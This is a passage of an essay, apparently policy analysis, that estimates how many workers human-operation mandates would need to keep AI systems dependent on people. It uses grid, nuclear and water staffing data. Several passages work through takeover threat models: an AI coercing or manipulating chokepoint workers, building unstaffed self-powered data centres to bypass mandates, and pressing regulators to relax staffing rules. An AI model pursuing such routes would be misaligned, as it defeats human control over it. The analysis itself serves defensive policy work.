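# How many workers human chokepoints against AI takeover would require

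## What human chokepoints are and why population decline is raised against them

A human chokepoint is a point at which a physical system cannot operate, or cannot take a given step, unless a person acts. A power grid has one if its breakers close only when an operator turns a key, and a chip plant has one if a technician has to release each batch of wafers by hand. The physical economy is full of such points today because machines cannot yet do all the work. Some people who worry about AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control over society against the will of the people in it) would like to keep a number of them deliberately, even once machines could do the work. They would do this through a human-operation mandate, a law or rule requiring that people, not machines, fill certain posts or approve certain actions.

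Many rich countries are ageing, and their workforces are shrinking or soon will be. A common objection to human-operation mandates, which are laws that reserve jobs for humans, is that these trends will make them impossible or too costly to staff. Whether this demographic objection is right depends on how many workers a given mandate would need.

### What an AI still needs people for

An AI system runs on chips, the chips sit in a building that needs power and cooling, and all of it wears out. An AI that attacked the people who repair the grid would eventually lose its own electricity, however capable it was.

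This constraint would no longer hold if AI systems became what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) imagines that every human suddenly dies. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could then go on copying itself indefinitely, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots already in place. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace the power infrastructure and the buildings. They could grow at first by making their code more efficient and fitting more copies on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. After that, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres with new power sources.

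No industry is close to this now. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra writes that if people stopped working in any major sector today, its output would fall to zero. Combine harvesters, for example, would sit idle. She names three later stages. At "adequacy", the machines can produce some output by themselves, however badly. At "parity", a sector would lose more output from removing the AIs than from removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Before adequacy, a mandate isn't needed to keep AIs dependent on people, because they already are. After adequacy, the mandate has to maintain that dependence. Near supremacy, every person it keeps in the loop reduces output, which gives companies a growing reason to get around it.

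Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could do without human workers. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is far too fast. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years and gave a median of fifty. His reasons mostly concern the physical limits of robots. Robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human ones, and a robot that has to return to the factory every week would be impractical in a mine. He also cites Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed close to widespread use six years earlier but still haven't reached it. If Lee is right, human chokepoints will persist for decades without legislation. The argument for a mandate requires only that Cotra's shorter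 forecast be plausible.

### How a law could keep the dependence in place

Cotra's definition depends on where people have installed AI as well as on what AI can do. A system might be able to run a power plant and still not be self-sufficient, because humans had kept the construction and maintenance of power plants for themselves. If everyone then died, the AIs might struggle to build the robots they needed before the grid failed, although she allows that they might find a creative way out. A human-operation mandate would work by keeping AI out of jobs it was able to do.

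The forum post *Lessons from the Cold War* makes roughly this proposal. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in turn, and the post suggests a similar arrangement in which an AI could not outlive the humans it attacked. It proposes delaying the full handover of critical infrastructure, securing the supply chain for AI chips, and designing specialised data centres that need human intervention to run. The post concedes that an airtight system looks unrealistic, since a rogue AI would only need to control enough infrastructure to survive and then dominate. It also leaves open how an AI might circumvent the arrangement.

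Some laws already require people to operate machinery, and the clearest are in the nuclear industry. In July 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a rule requiring every nuclear power unit to keep a minimum number of licensed operators on shift at all times. Current NRC regulations in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) generally forbid a plant's owner to let anyone but a licensed operator work the controls. They also require the owner to maintain the approved staffing until the reactor has permanently shut down and its fuel has been removed. Even "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which the regulations class separately from plants that depend on operator interaction, must plan for enough operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and to hold responsibility at all times.

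So a staffing rule can last for decades, and legislators can apply it to plants that depend less on their operators. But these rules exist to prevent accidents, and they bind the plant's owner. The owner's licence would not restrain an AI that had seized a reactor's control system. People also break the rules. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a plant where, while the reactor was running, both reactor operators on shift walked out of the control room and left a senior operator with three unlicensed trainees. A mandate creates a chokepoint in the full sense only if the equipment is built to stop, or never start, without the person. *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, where the system cannot take a high-impact action until someone approves it, from a "human-in-command" arrangement, where people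 set goals and limits and the AI operates within them. A human-in-the-loop arrangement contains a chokepoint, but a human-in-command one may not, because nothing halts if the people who set the limits go home.

Mandates also range from narrow ones, which cover a few decisions, control rooms or sites, to broad ones, which require a crew at every facility of a given kind, such as every port or substation. Some mandates would require staff capable of manual operation, which means running the equipment by hand or with local controls, without its usual automated system.

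In a footnote to the January Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra says she does not expect regulation, cultural drag or physical bottlenecks to delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the raw capabilities exist. Her reasons are that the industry is lightly regulated and likes new technology, that AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can, and that they can buy or build a replacement where a supplier is slow. This is a serious objection to the hope that regulation will preserve human jobs by accident. It is a weaker objection to a law written to preserve them, because her reasons describe AI companies and chip designers, while the obvious places for a mandate include power plants and ports, where regulators already have some authority. Still, a mandate in one country would not stop a company from building its automated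 plant in another.

Cotra raises a second difficulty. AI systems that still rely on people for key physical tasks might take over and keep control by manipulating or coercing those people, and a chokepoint offers no protection if its workers comply.

### The demographic objection, premise by premise

The governments most worried about their workforces are trying to rely less on human labour, which human chokepoints would require. *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026) describes how South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore have come to treat AI as a labour policy that can compensate for shrinking workforces, mismatched skills and limits on immigration. Japan wants 10 million AI robots in its workplaces by 2040, by which time its population is expected to have fallen by almost 11 million (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by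 2040*). South Korea's population is expected to fall from 51.8 million to 36.2 million by 2072 (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch*). A minister in Seoul or Tokyo might reasonably ask who would fill the jobs if a safety law kept humans in work that robots could do.

Written out as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

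1. The workforce is shrinking. ("Whether population decline would leave the posts unfilled" tests this.)
2. The posts that a mandate reserves for people are many. ("The case that a very small workforce is enough" and "The case that crews are needed at every plant, port and depot" give the opposing answers. "Whether people must only stop a system or also run it by hand" and "How many people must be able to refuse" test what decides between them.)
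3. Employers cannot move workers into those posts from other jobs. ("Whether population decline would leave the posts unfilled" tests this as well.)
4. Therefore the mandate fails, because the posts stand empty or because filling them costs more than the country will bear. ("Five designs of mandate and the workforce each would need" tests this conclusion design by design.)

The figures for Japan and South Korea support only the first premise, and only indirectly, since they count everybody and not just people of working age. The second premise matters because a country can lose a third of its population and still find a few thousand control-room operators, while a mandate that needed millions of people would be a heavy burden even for a country whose workforce was growing. The third matters because a national shortage of workers does not automatically mean a shortage in any one occupation.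 Employers can pay more, retrain people or hire from industries that are shedding staff. Population decline would make the mandate fail only if all three premises are true.

### Two counts that are easy to confuse

The number of people that human chokepoints require can mean two things. The staffing requirement is the number of people a mandate obliges employers or the state to employ. The cooperation requirement is the number of people whose work an AI would need to keep itself running and growing. The demographic objection is about the staffing requirement, but the safety a mandate provides depends on the cooperation requirement, because people can more easily refuse an AI that needs a great many willing people than one that needs a handful.

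The two numbers can differ greatly. Without any mandate the staffing requirement is zero, yet an AI today would need an enormous number of people. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many it would need in future. Cotra raised the possibility of an AI civilisation with millions of robot bodies and only thousands of humans, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI directed. Lee thought the number would be far larger, perhaps tens of millions, because the tasks left to humans are scattered across many places. If a resource comes from a particular mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

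An AI could also need fewer workers than the law requires. To use invented numbers, suppose a law requires people at 100 sites with three posts each, and an AI needs only ten of those sites to survive. If it could coerce the staff into working twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week, two people would cover each post, and it would need 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 people. The state would be paying for a much larger workforce than the AI would have to win over, so adding staff to a mandate does not by itself make it safer.

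### From posts to workers

The staffing requirement follows from a short formula:

**workers = sites × posts per site × staffing factor**

A post is one position that someone must fill at all required hours, though not always the same person. The staffing factor is the number of employees needed to keep one post filled. A post staffed day and night must be covered for 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. The staffing factor must be higher than 4.2 because employees fall ill, take holidays and go on courses.

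It is easier to allow for absences by counting hours over a year. Liebert and Miller (2001) set out the method for the US Justice Department in *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails*. Their examples are about prison officers, but the same calculation applies to any post. A full-time employee is contracted for 2,086 hours a year. In their worked example, 1,752 hours remain after vacation, compensatory time, sick leave, training and other absences. A round-the-clock post needs 8,760 hours of cover a year, so the staffing factor, or number of full-time employees per post, is 5.0 (8,760 ÷ 1,752). Their sample form lists five classes of staff, each absent for between 304 and 379 hours a year, and the same calculation gives factors between 4.9 and 5.1. Liebert and Miller also warn that managers tend to forget long-term illness and the time it takes to fill a vacancy, and leaving out either makes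 the factor too low.

The factor also varies with national rules. *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, a calculation by the scheduling vendor soon.works, gives 4.47 employees for a post in the United States and 6.15 for the same post in France. Five is a fair round number, and using the French figure instead would raise any total by 23 percent (6.15 ÷ 5). A post staffed only 40 hours a week has a factor of about 1.2 (2,086 ÷ 1,752), so a mandate that requires approvals only during office hours would need about a quarter as many people.

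A small mandate covering 100 sites, with three posts at each and five people per post to staff it day and night, would need 1,500 people (100 × 3 × 5). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) puts total US employment at 170.3 million in 2025 and projects modest growth to 2035. The 1,500 people would be about 0.0009 percent of the 2025 total. Instructors and managers would be additional, but some of the 1,500 might not be new hires, since a mandate may keep existing operators where they are.

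Only a very different mandate would reach even one percent of US employment, or 1.7 million people. The law would have to cover about 113,500 sites with three posts each, or about 17,000 sites with twenty posts each (arithmetic).

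## The case that a very small workforce is enough

A few people in a control room can direct a power grid that serves a whole state. A mandate to keep people in that room would cover the entire grid for a few dozen salaries. Most of the posts already exist, as do rules on who may fill them, so a narrow mandate would mainly stop employers from abolishing them. If a narrow mandate were enough to keep an AI dependent on people, the second premise of the demographic objection, that a mandate reserves many posts, would be false.

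This argument rests on staffing figures. The electricity industry is a good place to test it because AI systems cannot run without power and American regulators have overseen the staffing of grid and reactor control rooms for decades.

### New York's grid in the spring of 2020

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) directs the state's high-voltage grid, telling power plants and local utilities what to do to keep supply matched to demand from moment to moment. When COVID-19 reached New York, an outbreak among its operators could have emptied the control room, so NYISO asked for volunteers to live at work. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) counts 37 volunteers: 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. They moved into trailers on 23 March 2020 and stayed for eight weeks.

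The night shift lived at the primary control centre and the day shift at the backup, 15 miles away, so the crews had no contact when they changed over. Each shift lasted 12 hours. According to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*, seven people were on duty at any one time for a population of nearly 20 million, or about one for every 2.9 million New Yorkers.

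The lockdown had reduced demand, which may have made a crew of seven easier to sustain, but the work was still not simple. Voltage can spike when demand falls and power plants stay online, so NYISO operators who had never seen daytime demand so low had to concentrate on keeping voltage within safe limits.

The episode is also a check on the staffing factor. Thirty-one operators for seven posts is 4.4 operators per post (31 ÷ 7), a little below the round figure of five. Seven posts need 1,176 hours of cover a week (7 × 168), or about 38 hours per operator if they shared the shifts evenly, which is roughly an ordinary working week even though they slept beside the control room. The factor was probably below five because volunteers in isolation took few holidays and courses. It rises to 4.7 if the two managers are counted, and to 5.3 if all 37 people are. NYISO's full roster may have been larger,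 since sequestration was optional.

In an emergency, fourteen operators would have been enough, with two people per post. Each would have worked 84 hours a week. That is just under the 86-hour limit that the NRC asked nuclear plants to observe during the same pandemic, according to POWER's *NYISO Workers Now Living at Grid Control Centers*.

If the whole United States, with roughly 340 million people, staffed its grid control rooms in the same proportion as New York, it would need 17 operations of New York's size, or about 630 people including cooks (17 × 37). That is less than 0.0004 percent of US employment, and no forecast decline in the workforce would make that many people hard to find.

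### The people who received the instructions

But 630 is far too low, because NYISO's operators only directed the system. When they called for more power, somebody at a plant had to supply it, and when they wanted a line out of service, a utility had to switch it off.

The Independent Power Producers of New York is a trade association for companies that own power plants in the state. Its *COVID-19 and the Power Sector* (May 2020) reported that the New York Power Authority, the state's public power utility, and the utilities that own the transmission lines had also sequestered employees at their control centres and power plants. According to POWER, the Power Authority isolated workers at two large hydroelectric dams, a pumped-storage plant, two fossil-fuel plants and its main and backup transmission stations.

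Private generating companies had no duty to do the same, but they still needed their crews. IPPNY, the Power Authority and the utility National Grid signed an agreement to consider lending trained staff if illness disrupted a plant. New York officials also advised plant operators to carry letters identifying them as essential workers. The 37 were therefore the top layer of a much larger workforce.

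The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid, has recognised this layering in its rules. In a statement on training requirements, FERC says that staff in local control centres control a significant part of the system, sometimes following step-by-step instructions and sometimes applying procedures set in advance. It argues that leaving them out of the training rules creates a "reliability gap". A rule requiring human operators only in the top control room would leave much the same gap, since an AI in charge of the local centres could ignore the people above it.

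An AI might not need NYISO's control room. A spokesperson for Con Edison, the utility that serves New York City, told POWER that if the room became unusable for any reason, Con Edison and National Grid would take over its reliability functions. They rehearse this every year. The arrangement protects well against a pandemic or a fire, but it also means that the seven people on duty were not a full chokepoint, because the utilities would have kept the power on if they had walked out. A mandate would have to cover the fallback rooms as well.

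A small workforce might be enough, because a mandate only has to cover enough people that the power stops, or never starts, without them. If every large plant were built to start only on a human dispatcher's command, the dispatchers would be a chokepoint no matter how many robots worked at the plants. But somebody would have to prevent the AI from rewiring the plants, and the arrangement wouldn't restrain an AI whose data centre could run on its own generators without the grid.

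### Counting every operator and dispatcher

A safer estimate includes everyone in the United States who operates a power plant or dispatches electricity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* counts 43,700 of these jobs in 2025.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators (non-nuclear) | 29,800 | 28,300 | $102,040 |
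| Power distributors and dispatchers | 8,600 | 8,700 | $106,730 |
| Nuclear power reactor operators | 5,200 | 4,900 | $122,890 |
| All three | 43,700 | 42,000 | $105,080 |

The distributors and dispatchers alone outnumber the 630 people in the New York extrapolation by nearly 14 to one, which suggests how much the top layer leaves out. Even so, all 43,700 jobs employ only about one in 3,900 US workers. If each post takes five workers to staff around the clock, they would fill about 8,700 posts.

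The median pay for these 43,700 workers is $105,080 a year, roughly double the US median of $50,980. If their average pay is the same as their median, together they earn about $4.6 billion a year, or $13.50 for each US resident. Employers already pay these wages, so the mandate would add costs only once machines could do the work for less.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the total to fall by 4 percent by 2035, a loss of 1,700 jobs. It attributes this to more efficient plants, modernised control rooms, smart-grid technology and declines in some forms of generation. It expects only dispatcher jobs to grow, by 1 percent. Software can take over tasks such as rerouting power during an outage, but the Bureau thinks a complex grid will still need some dispatchers. A law that froze employment at its 2025 level would therefore have to save only 1,700 jobs over the decade. The industry would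 still have to recruit, since the Bureau projects about 3,400 openings a year as people retire or change occupation.

These projections are only a rough guide. An earlier round, reproduced in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, projected that the number of non-nuclear plant operators would fall by 11 percent between 2024 and 2034, while the newer one projects a 5 percent fall by 2035. More importantly, both reflect fairly ordinary automation. If AI became able to run every control room, a mandate would be keeping all 43,700 jobs in place against employers' interests. It would require no more workers than before, but the pressure to repeal or evade it would be much greater.

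The count also leaves out mechanics, line workers and other field crews who work all over the country, some of them inside the plants. In *Manning Madness*, the blogger Devanney describes a 450-megawatt coal plant in North Carolina that ran with a total of 14 people per shift. He argues that ten per shift would be plenty for a nuclear plant, but that is a critic's view of what staffing ought to be. At a staffing factor of five, the coal plant's 14 people per shift comes to 70 workers. A complete crew for one plant is therefore small, and the total becomes large only when a mandate covers a great many plants.

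### The certified operators who run the grid

Something close to a human-operation mandate already applies to grid control rooms. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become enforceable in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's standard on control-room staff, PER-003-2 (*Operating Personnel Credentials*), covers reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across wide regions; balancing authorities, which match supply to demand; and transmission operators, which run the lines.

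Each of these organisations must staff its real-time operating positions that involve tasks affecting reliability with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. The certificate shows competence in areas such as emergency operations and voltage control. Someone without one may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility for it. The organisation must keep a list of its positions, proof of each operator's certificate and work schedules showing who was on duty. The standard classes every violation as "severe".

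The obligation dates from 1 April 2005, when the first version of NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* took effect. In March 2007 FERC approved an initial set of 83 reliability standards, including four on staffing and training, which gave them legal force. NERC rewrote the rule in 2011 and added the footnote on supervision in 2018. Alberta plans to apply its own version from July 2029 at the earliest, according to *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a standard from AESO, the province's grid operator.

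The industry has not always kept to the rule, however. From March to December 2020, FERC and NERC accepted the pandemic as a reason for failing to obtain or maintain certificates, as IPPNY told its members. Organisations that put uncertified operators on shift had to notify the regional bodies that enforce the standards. The concession was sensible, but it shows that a government may relax a staffing rule when it has to choose between the rule and the electricity supply. An AI that wanted to remove human operators could try to force a similar choice.

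Few people hold the certificate. According to the exam-preparation site NERC Exam, North America has more than 10,000 active certified operators. This is a commercial site's round number, but it is plausible given that the United States has 8,600 distributors and dispatchers, the certificate also covers Canada and northern Mexico, and some holders probably work in other jobs.

PER-003-2 has a large gap as a model for a mandate because it governs who may fill a position but sets no minimum number of positions. A company that automated nine of its ten desks could comply by putting one certified operator at the tenth. To preserve a chokepoint, a law would have to set a minimum number of positions or name the actions that only a person may take.

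### The minimum crew in a nuclear control room

The US nuclear industry has a fixed staffing minimum, set by a rule that followed the Three Mile Island accident, 10 CFR 50.54(m). NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) recounts that, before the accident, regulations required one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1980 NRC staff told plants to keep a licensed senior operator in the control room at all times, except during cold shutdown. Plants therefore needed at least two senior operators on site, so that the shift supervisor could leave the room to walk round the plant.

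In *Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants*, Dircks (1982) asked the commissioners to put such a requirement into regulation. When they approved the final rule in April 1983, individual plants' technical specifications already contained most of it, and NRC staff expected it to have minimal impact on the companies. The rule took effect on 1 January 1984, according to NRC's *Task HF1*, and has applied for more than forty years.

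That history helps the case for a small workforce, because a rule that writes existing practice into law needs hardly any new workers at first. A mandate that humans operate control rooms could start the same way, with extra staffing appearing only as companies became able to manage without their existing staff.

The nuclear rule also supports the staffing factor of five, because NRC reviewers check that a plant's staffing plan includes enough licensed personnel for at least five shift rotations. US power reactors have about 3,600 active licensed operators, and research and test reactors have another 350, according to NRC's *Operator Licensing*. At five operators per post, the 3,600 could staff at most 720 posts day and night. The 5,200 reactor operators in the employment statistics probably include trainees, who usually work at a plant before they get a licence.

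As NRC's *Issue 175* notes, the rule sets a minimum number of licensed operators but no number for the unlicensed staff on a shift, and separate regulations cover fire brigades and emergency personnel. The 3,600 operators therefore direct nuclear plants somewhat as NYISO's operators direct the grid, though they are much closer to the machinery.

Two existing rules put qualified people in the control rooms of the whole high-voltage grid and every commercial reactor. Together, some 10,000 grid operators and 3,600 reactor operators would be about 0.008 percent of US employment, even if all the grid operators worked in the United States.

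A law can also make a reactor depend on its crew. POWER reported that the NRC's position during the pandemic was that nuclear plants would have to shut down if they lacked adequate staff. But the shutdown depends on the company obeying the regulator and on somebody noticing that the crew is short. NRC investigators found that in October 1993 the control room at Byron Station in Illinois was below the legal minimum staffing for about 22 minutes, with one reactor at full power, before the operators realised that their only senior colleague had left.

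Small crews are also fragile because having enough workers nationally does not guarantee enough at each site. In March 2025, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute met NRC staff after its research reactor was left with no licensed operators, according to a list of regulatory documents kept by TRTR, an association of research reactors. Power-reactor operators cannot fill in at other plants, because their licences are valid only at the plant named on them. Each site therefore needs its own reserve. A very small workforce may also be easier for an AI to win over or coerce.

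For new reactors, the NRC is moving away from the fixed minimum. Under its Part 53 regulations, an applicant proposes its own crew size and supports it with an analysis of what operators would have to do. The guidance allows for plans to run reactors at several sites from one control room. NRC staff have already accepted a plan for the NuScale reactor without the dedicated technical adviser that shifts at older plants often include, partly because the design relies less on its operators to act. This is a reasonable way to set staffing for safety, but it would be a poor way to preserve human chokepoints because the required crew can shrink as the machines improve. A mandate against AI takeover would have to keep its minimum in place even after a company had shown that its plant could run safely with nobody there.

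## The case that crews are needed at every plant, port and depot

The case for a large workforce starts from physical work done all over the country. A dispatcher can take a power line out of service, but somebody else has to climb the tower and repair it. Machines may be slow to take over such work, so an AI might need people in many places. A law that protected only the control rooms would also leave an AI free to build what it needed elsewhere.

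### One person at every mine

In his 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, Lee gave other examples besides the mine in Chile, including logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but someone would have to be there for the last 1 percent, and the person at the mine can't also do that work on another continent.

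The number of workers needed is large because the sites are far apart. Suppose robots do 99 percent of the work of 100 miners. If all 100 worked at one mine, one person could do the rest. But if they were spread across 100 mines far from each other, each mine would still need someone nearby, and those 100 people would spend most of their time waiting.

Growth could also keep the number of workers up. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, such as robots bolted to a factory floor, and to pair them with people who carry parts or fix the robots when they break. Companies would automate 95 to 99 percent of the job, hire people for the rest and then expand production. If people did 1 percent of the work and output grew a hundredfold, the company would employ as many people as before.

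Lee has another reason to doubt Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough. An AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could use bad robots instead and repair or replace them every week. Human labour is hard to replace only when an AI needs a lot of it, because even expensive, unreliable machines are good enough in small numbers. If he is right, an AI that depended on just a few thousand people would not need them for long.

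Idle time is the weak point in the argument. A company paying 100 people to wait at 100 mines has good reason to redesign the last 1 percent of the job, or to save that work for a travelling crew that visits each mine once a month. Cotra also expects general-purpose robots, which would make distance matter much less because a company could send the same model to every mine. Lee thinks specialised machines will stay cheaper, and he treats the number of humanoid robots in production as an early sign of who is right.

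They disagree in a similar way about knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating those workers is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first point is stronger for chip plants than for the obscure suppliers further up the chain, where automation is less profitable.

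### What the tens of millions refer to

Lee estimated that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people, but later in the conversation he said it might be millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI population, and Lee did not dispute it. Neither offered a calculation, and Cotra said she would like somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people in it.

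Both figures are guesses about the cooperation requirement, not about staffing requirements. Twenty million people would be 12 percent of US employment, and an ageing country would struggle badly to find them if a law required it. But the people in Lee's figure are spread across the world, at mines in Chile and chip plants in Taiwan, so no single country would have to supply them all. Most of the people in Cotra's figure already have these jobs and would keep them next year with or without a mandate.

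Lee's argument also concerns tasks that machines cannot do, and employers will hire people for those whether or not the law requires it. If he is right about the last 1 percent, there will be many human chokepoints at no cost to the state. The tens of millions of workers he describes might still be hard to recruit in a shrinking workforce, but repealing the mandate would not free any of them for other work.

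Turning either guess into a staffing requirement would require specifying which posts the law reserves for humans, how many such posts exist in the country that passes it, and how many hours a week each must be staffed. The workers employers would have hired anyway would then have to be subtracted.

### Building around the guarded rooms

The second argument for a broad mandate is that companies could bypass a narrow one, even if robots weren't clumsy. Suppose Congress required human operators in every grid control room and every nuclear plant. A company could put a data centre next to its own gas turbines and run the site without staff or a grid connection, so no dispatcher could cut it off. Cotra expects AI companies to replace slow suppliers for commercial reasons, and an AI preparing a takeover would have an even stronger reason to do so.

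Private electricity supply already exists on a small scale. The US Energy Information Administration's *Existing Capacity by Producer Type* lists 1,888 generators in the commercial sector, outside the power industry, in 2024, with a combined capacity of about 5,900 megawatts. That is less than half a percent of the power industry's capacity, but an AI trying to survive would need only a small part of the national supply.

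Water has a similar gap. Some factories, hospitals and office buildings have their own water systems, which the Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Information about Public Water Systems* classes separately from the community systems that supply homes. A mandate written for community systems would miss them. Even a mandate covering every public water system could miss a fully automated factory, because the federal definition includes only systems that supply water for people to consume, and a factory without workers may not do that.

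Still, even an isolated site usually depends on outside suppliers. The turbines burn gas delivered by pipeline and need spare parts from a factory. Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* debate, similarly said it was hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A mandate anywhere along the supply chain could work if the AI had no other source and couldn't stockpile enough to manage without one. The mandate would therefore need to be broader if there were more alternative sources.

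### How many sites there are

The most literal version of a broad mandate would keep someone on duty day and night at every site of a given kind. Official figures give a fair idea of how many workers that would take in the electricity and water sectors.

The United States had about 12,538 power plants with a capacity of at least one megawatt at the end of 2022 (EIA, 2023). It also has more than 79,000 transmission substations, where transformers and switches change the voltage of electricity and route it onward, according to *Sector Spotlight* (2023), a guide from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In July 2025 the country had 49,138 active community water systems, according to federal data reported by the research group EDGI in *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*.

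The table shows each number multiplied by the staffing factor of five, beside current employment in the nearest operating occupations. The electricity employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and are for 2025. The water figure is for May 2024 and comes from Singulariki, a website that compiles the Bureau's data.

| Kind of site | Sites | Workers needed for one post per site | Present employment |
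|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 12,538 | 62,690 | 35,000 plant and reactor operators |
| Transmission substations | 79,000 | 395,000 | 8,600 distributors and dispatchers, mostly in control rooms |
| Community water systems | 49,138 | 245,690 | 126,750 water and wastewater operators |
| Total | 140,676 | 703,380 | about 170,000 |

Putting one person at every site would require about 703,000 workers, or 0.4 percent of US employment. That is roughly four times the number who now do comparable work, so the mandate would create hundreds of thousands of new jobs.

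The number of ports, refineries, fuel depots and rail yards is an assumption. Suppose 5,000 of them matter and each needs twenty posts, because loading ships and sorting freight cars takes more people than watching a transformer. At five workers per post, they would require 500,000 workers. Some already work there. Singulariki gives 34,860 refinery operators, petroleum pump operators and gaugers, enough to fill about 7,000 of the 100,000 posts. Dockworkers and rail crews would fill many of the others. If there were twice as many sites, the total would rise by 500,000, or 0.3 percent of US employment.

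With these sites included, the mandate would need about 1.2 million people, or 0.7 percent of US employment. That assumes only one person on duty at each power plant, substation and water system. With three on duty, the total would be about 2.6 million, or 1.5 percent. At $58,260 a year, the median pay of a water operator, their wages would come to about $152 billion, or nearly $450 per US resident. Wages for the existing electricity operators and dispatchers come to $13.50 per resident.

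The broad case makes the second premise of the demographic objection plausible, because finding 2.6 million people for jobs that machines could do would be a serious burden, particularly in a country with a shrinking workforce. But 2.6 million is still far below the tens of millions in the *Asterisk* debate, even though the assumptions deliberately err on the high side.

### The essential workers of 2020

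The pandemic provides a higher ceiling. When US states closed workplaces in 2020, they exempted jobs they considered essential, and estimates put the number of people in those jobs in the tens of millions. A round figure of 50 million would be 29 percent of US employment in 2025, and no government could plausibly reserve that share of its workforce for human chokepoints.

These estimates greatly overstate how many workers an AI would need, because states were trying to keep a population alive and reasonably comfortable. They exempted hospitals, grocery shops and farms, which an AI would need only for any people working for it. The estimates also tended to count whole industries, including a power company's accountants as well as its line crews. And states wanted normal service to continue for everyone, whereas an AI could let the power fail in most of the country and keep a few regions running.

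The estimates are too low in one respect, because they cover only the United States and leave out the foreign mines and chip plants that Lee has in mind. This omission matters for the cooperation requirement, but it doesn't change how many Americans a US law would require employers to hire.

Total employment in the energy industry gives a tighter upper limit on the number of workers needed in that part of the economy. The Department of Energy counted 8.4 million energy jobs in 2025, about 5 percent of the US workforce, according to the local news outlet MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew*. Power plant operators, dispatchers and refinery operators together hold less than 1 percent of those jobs. A law requiring human workers throughout the industry could therefore need a hundred times as many people as one requiring only that the operators be human.

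### Places where nobody works today

More than half of the 703,000 workers in the table would be at substations, where a permanent crew makes the least sense. Many substations have no staff, according to a project description from EPRI, the power industry's research institute. EPRI is testing devices that detect intruders and wants to find out whether robots could help utilities see what is happening during an attack. CISA describes some substations as little more than a transformer and its switches. The smaller ones have no control house, only a cabinet in the yard.

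Some of the 79,000 are little more than a junction of wires. MARIS's *Electric Substations* (2016) describes an early version of the federal dataset behind the figure. That version includes "taps", the points where one transmission line branches off another, and also covers part of British Columbia and Alberta. A law that took the list literally would require people at the taps too.

The other two rows also contain many sites that nobody watches around the clock. At five operators per round-the-clock post, the 35,000 power plant and reactor operators could fill 7,000 posts, too few for one at each of the 12,538 plants. The 126,750 water operators could fill about 25,000, some of them at wastewater plants. Unless people with other job titles make up the difference, thousands of plants and water systems already run for much of the day with no operator present.

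Visits would require far fewer workers than permanent crews. CISA advises utilities to have staff check their substations regularly, preferably at varying times so that an attacker can't predict them. If each of the 79,000 substations needed four hours of work a week, including travel, the visits would occupy about 9,400 people (79,000 × 4 × 52 ÷ 1,752). Keeping one person at each substation around the clock would take 42 times as many.

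People already do much of this travelling work, and the amount will likely grow. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* projects that employment of substation and relay repairers will grow faster than average between 2024 and 2034, and that of power-line installers much faster, while the number of plant operators and dispatchers declines. These forecasts fit Lee's picture quite well, since control-room work would shrink while scattered physical work would expand.

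But repair crews are a slow chokepoint. If dispatchers stopped work at a grid that needed their commands, the effect could be immediate, whereas a substation without repairers would keep running until something broke. An AI could use that time to find other workers or build robots. A mandate could shorten the delay by requiring equipment that shuts down unless someone visits every week to reset it, though a missed visit would then black out the neighbourhood.

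### Where one site can stand for many

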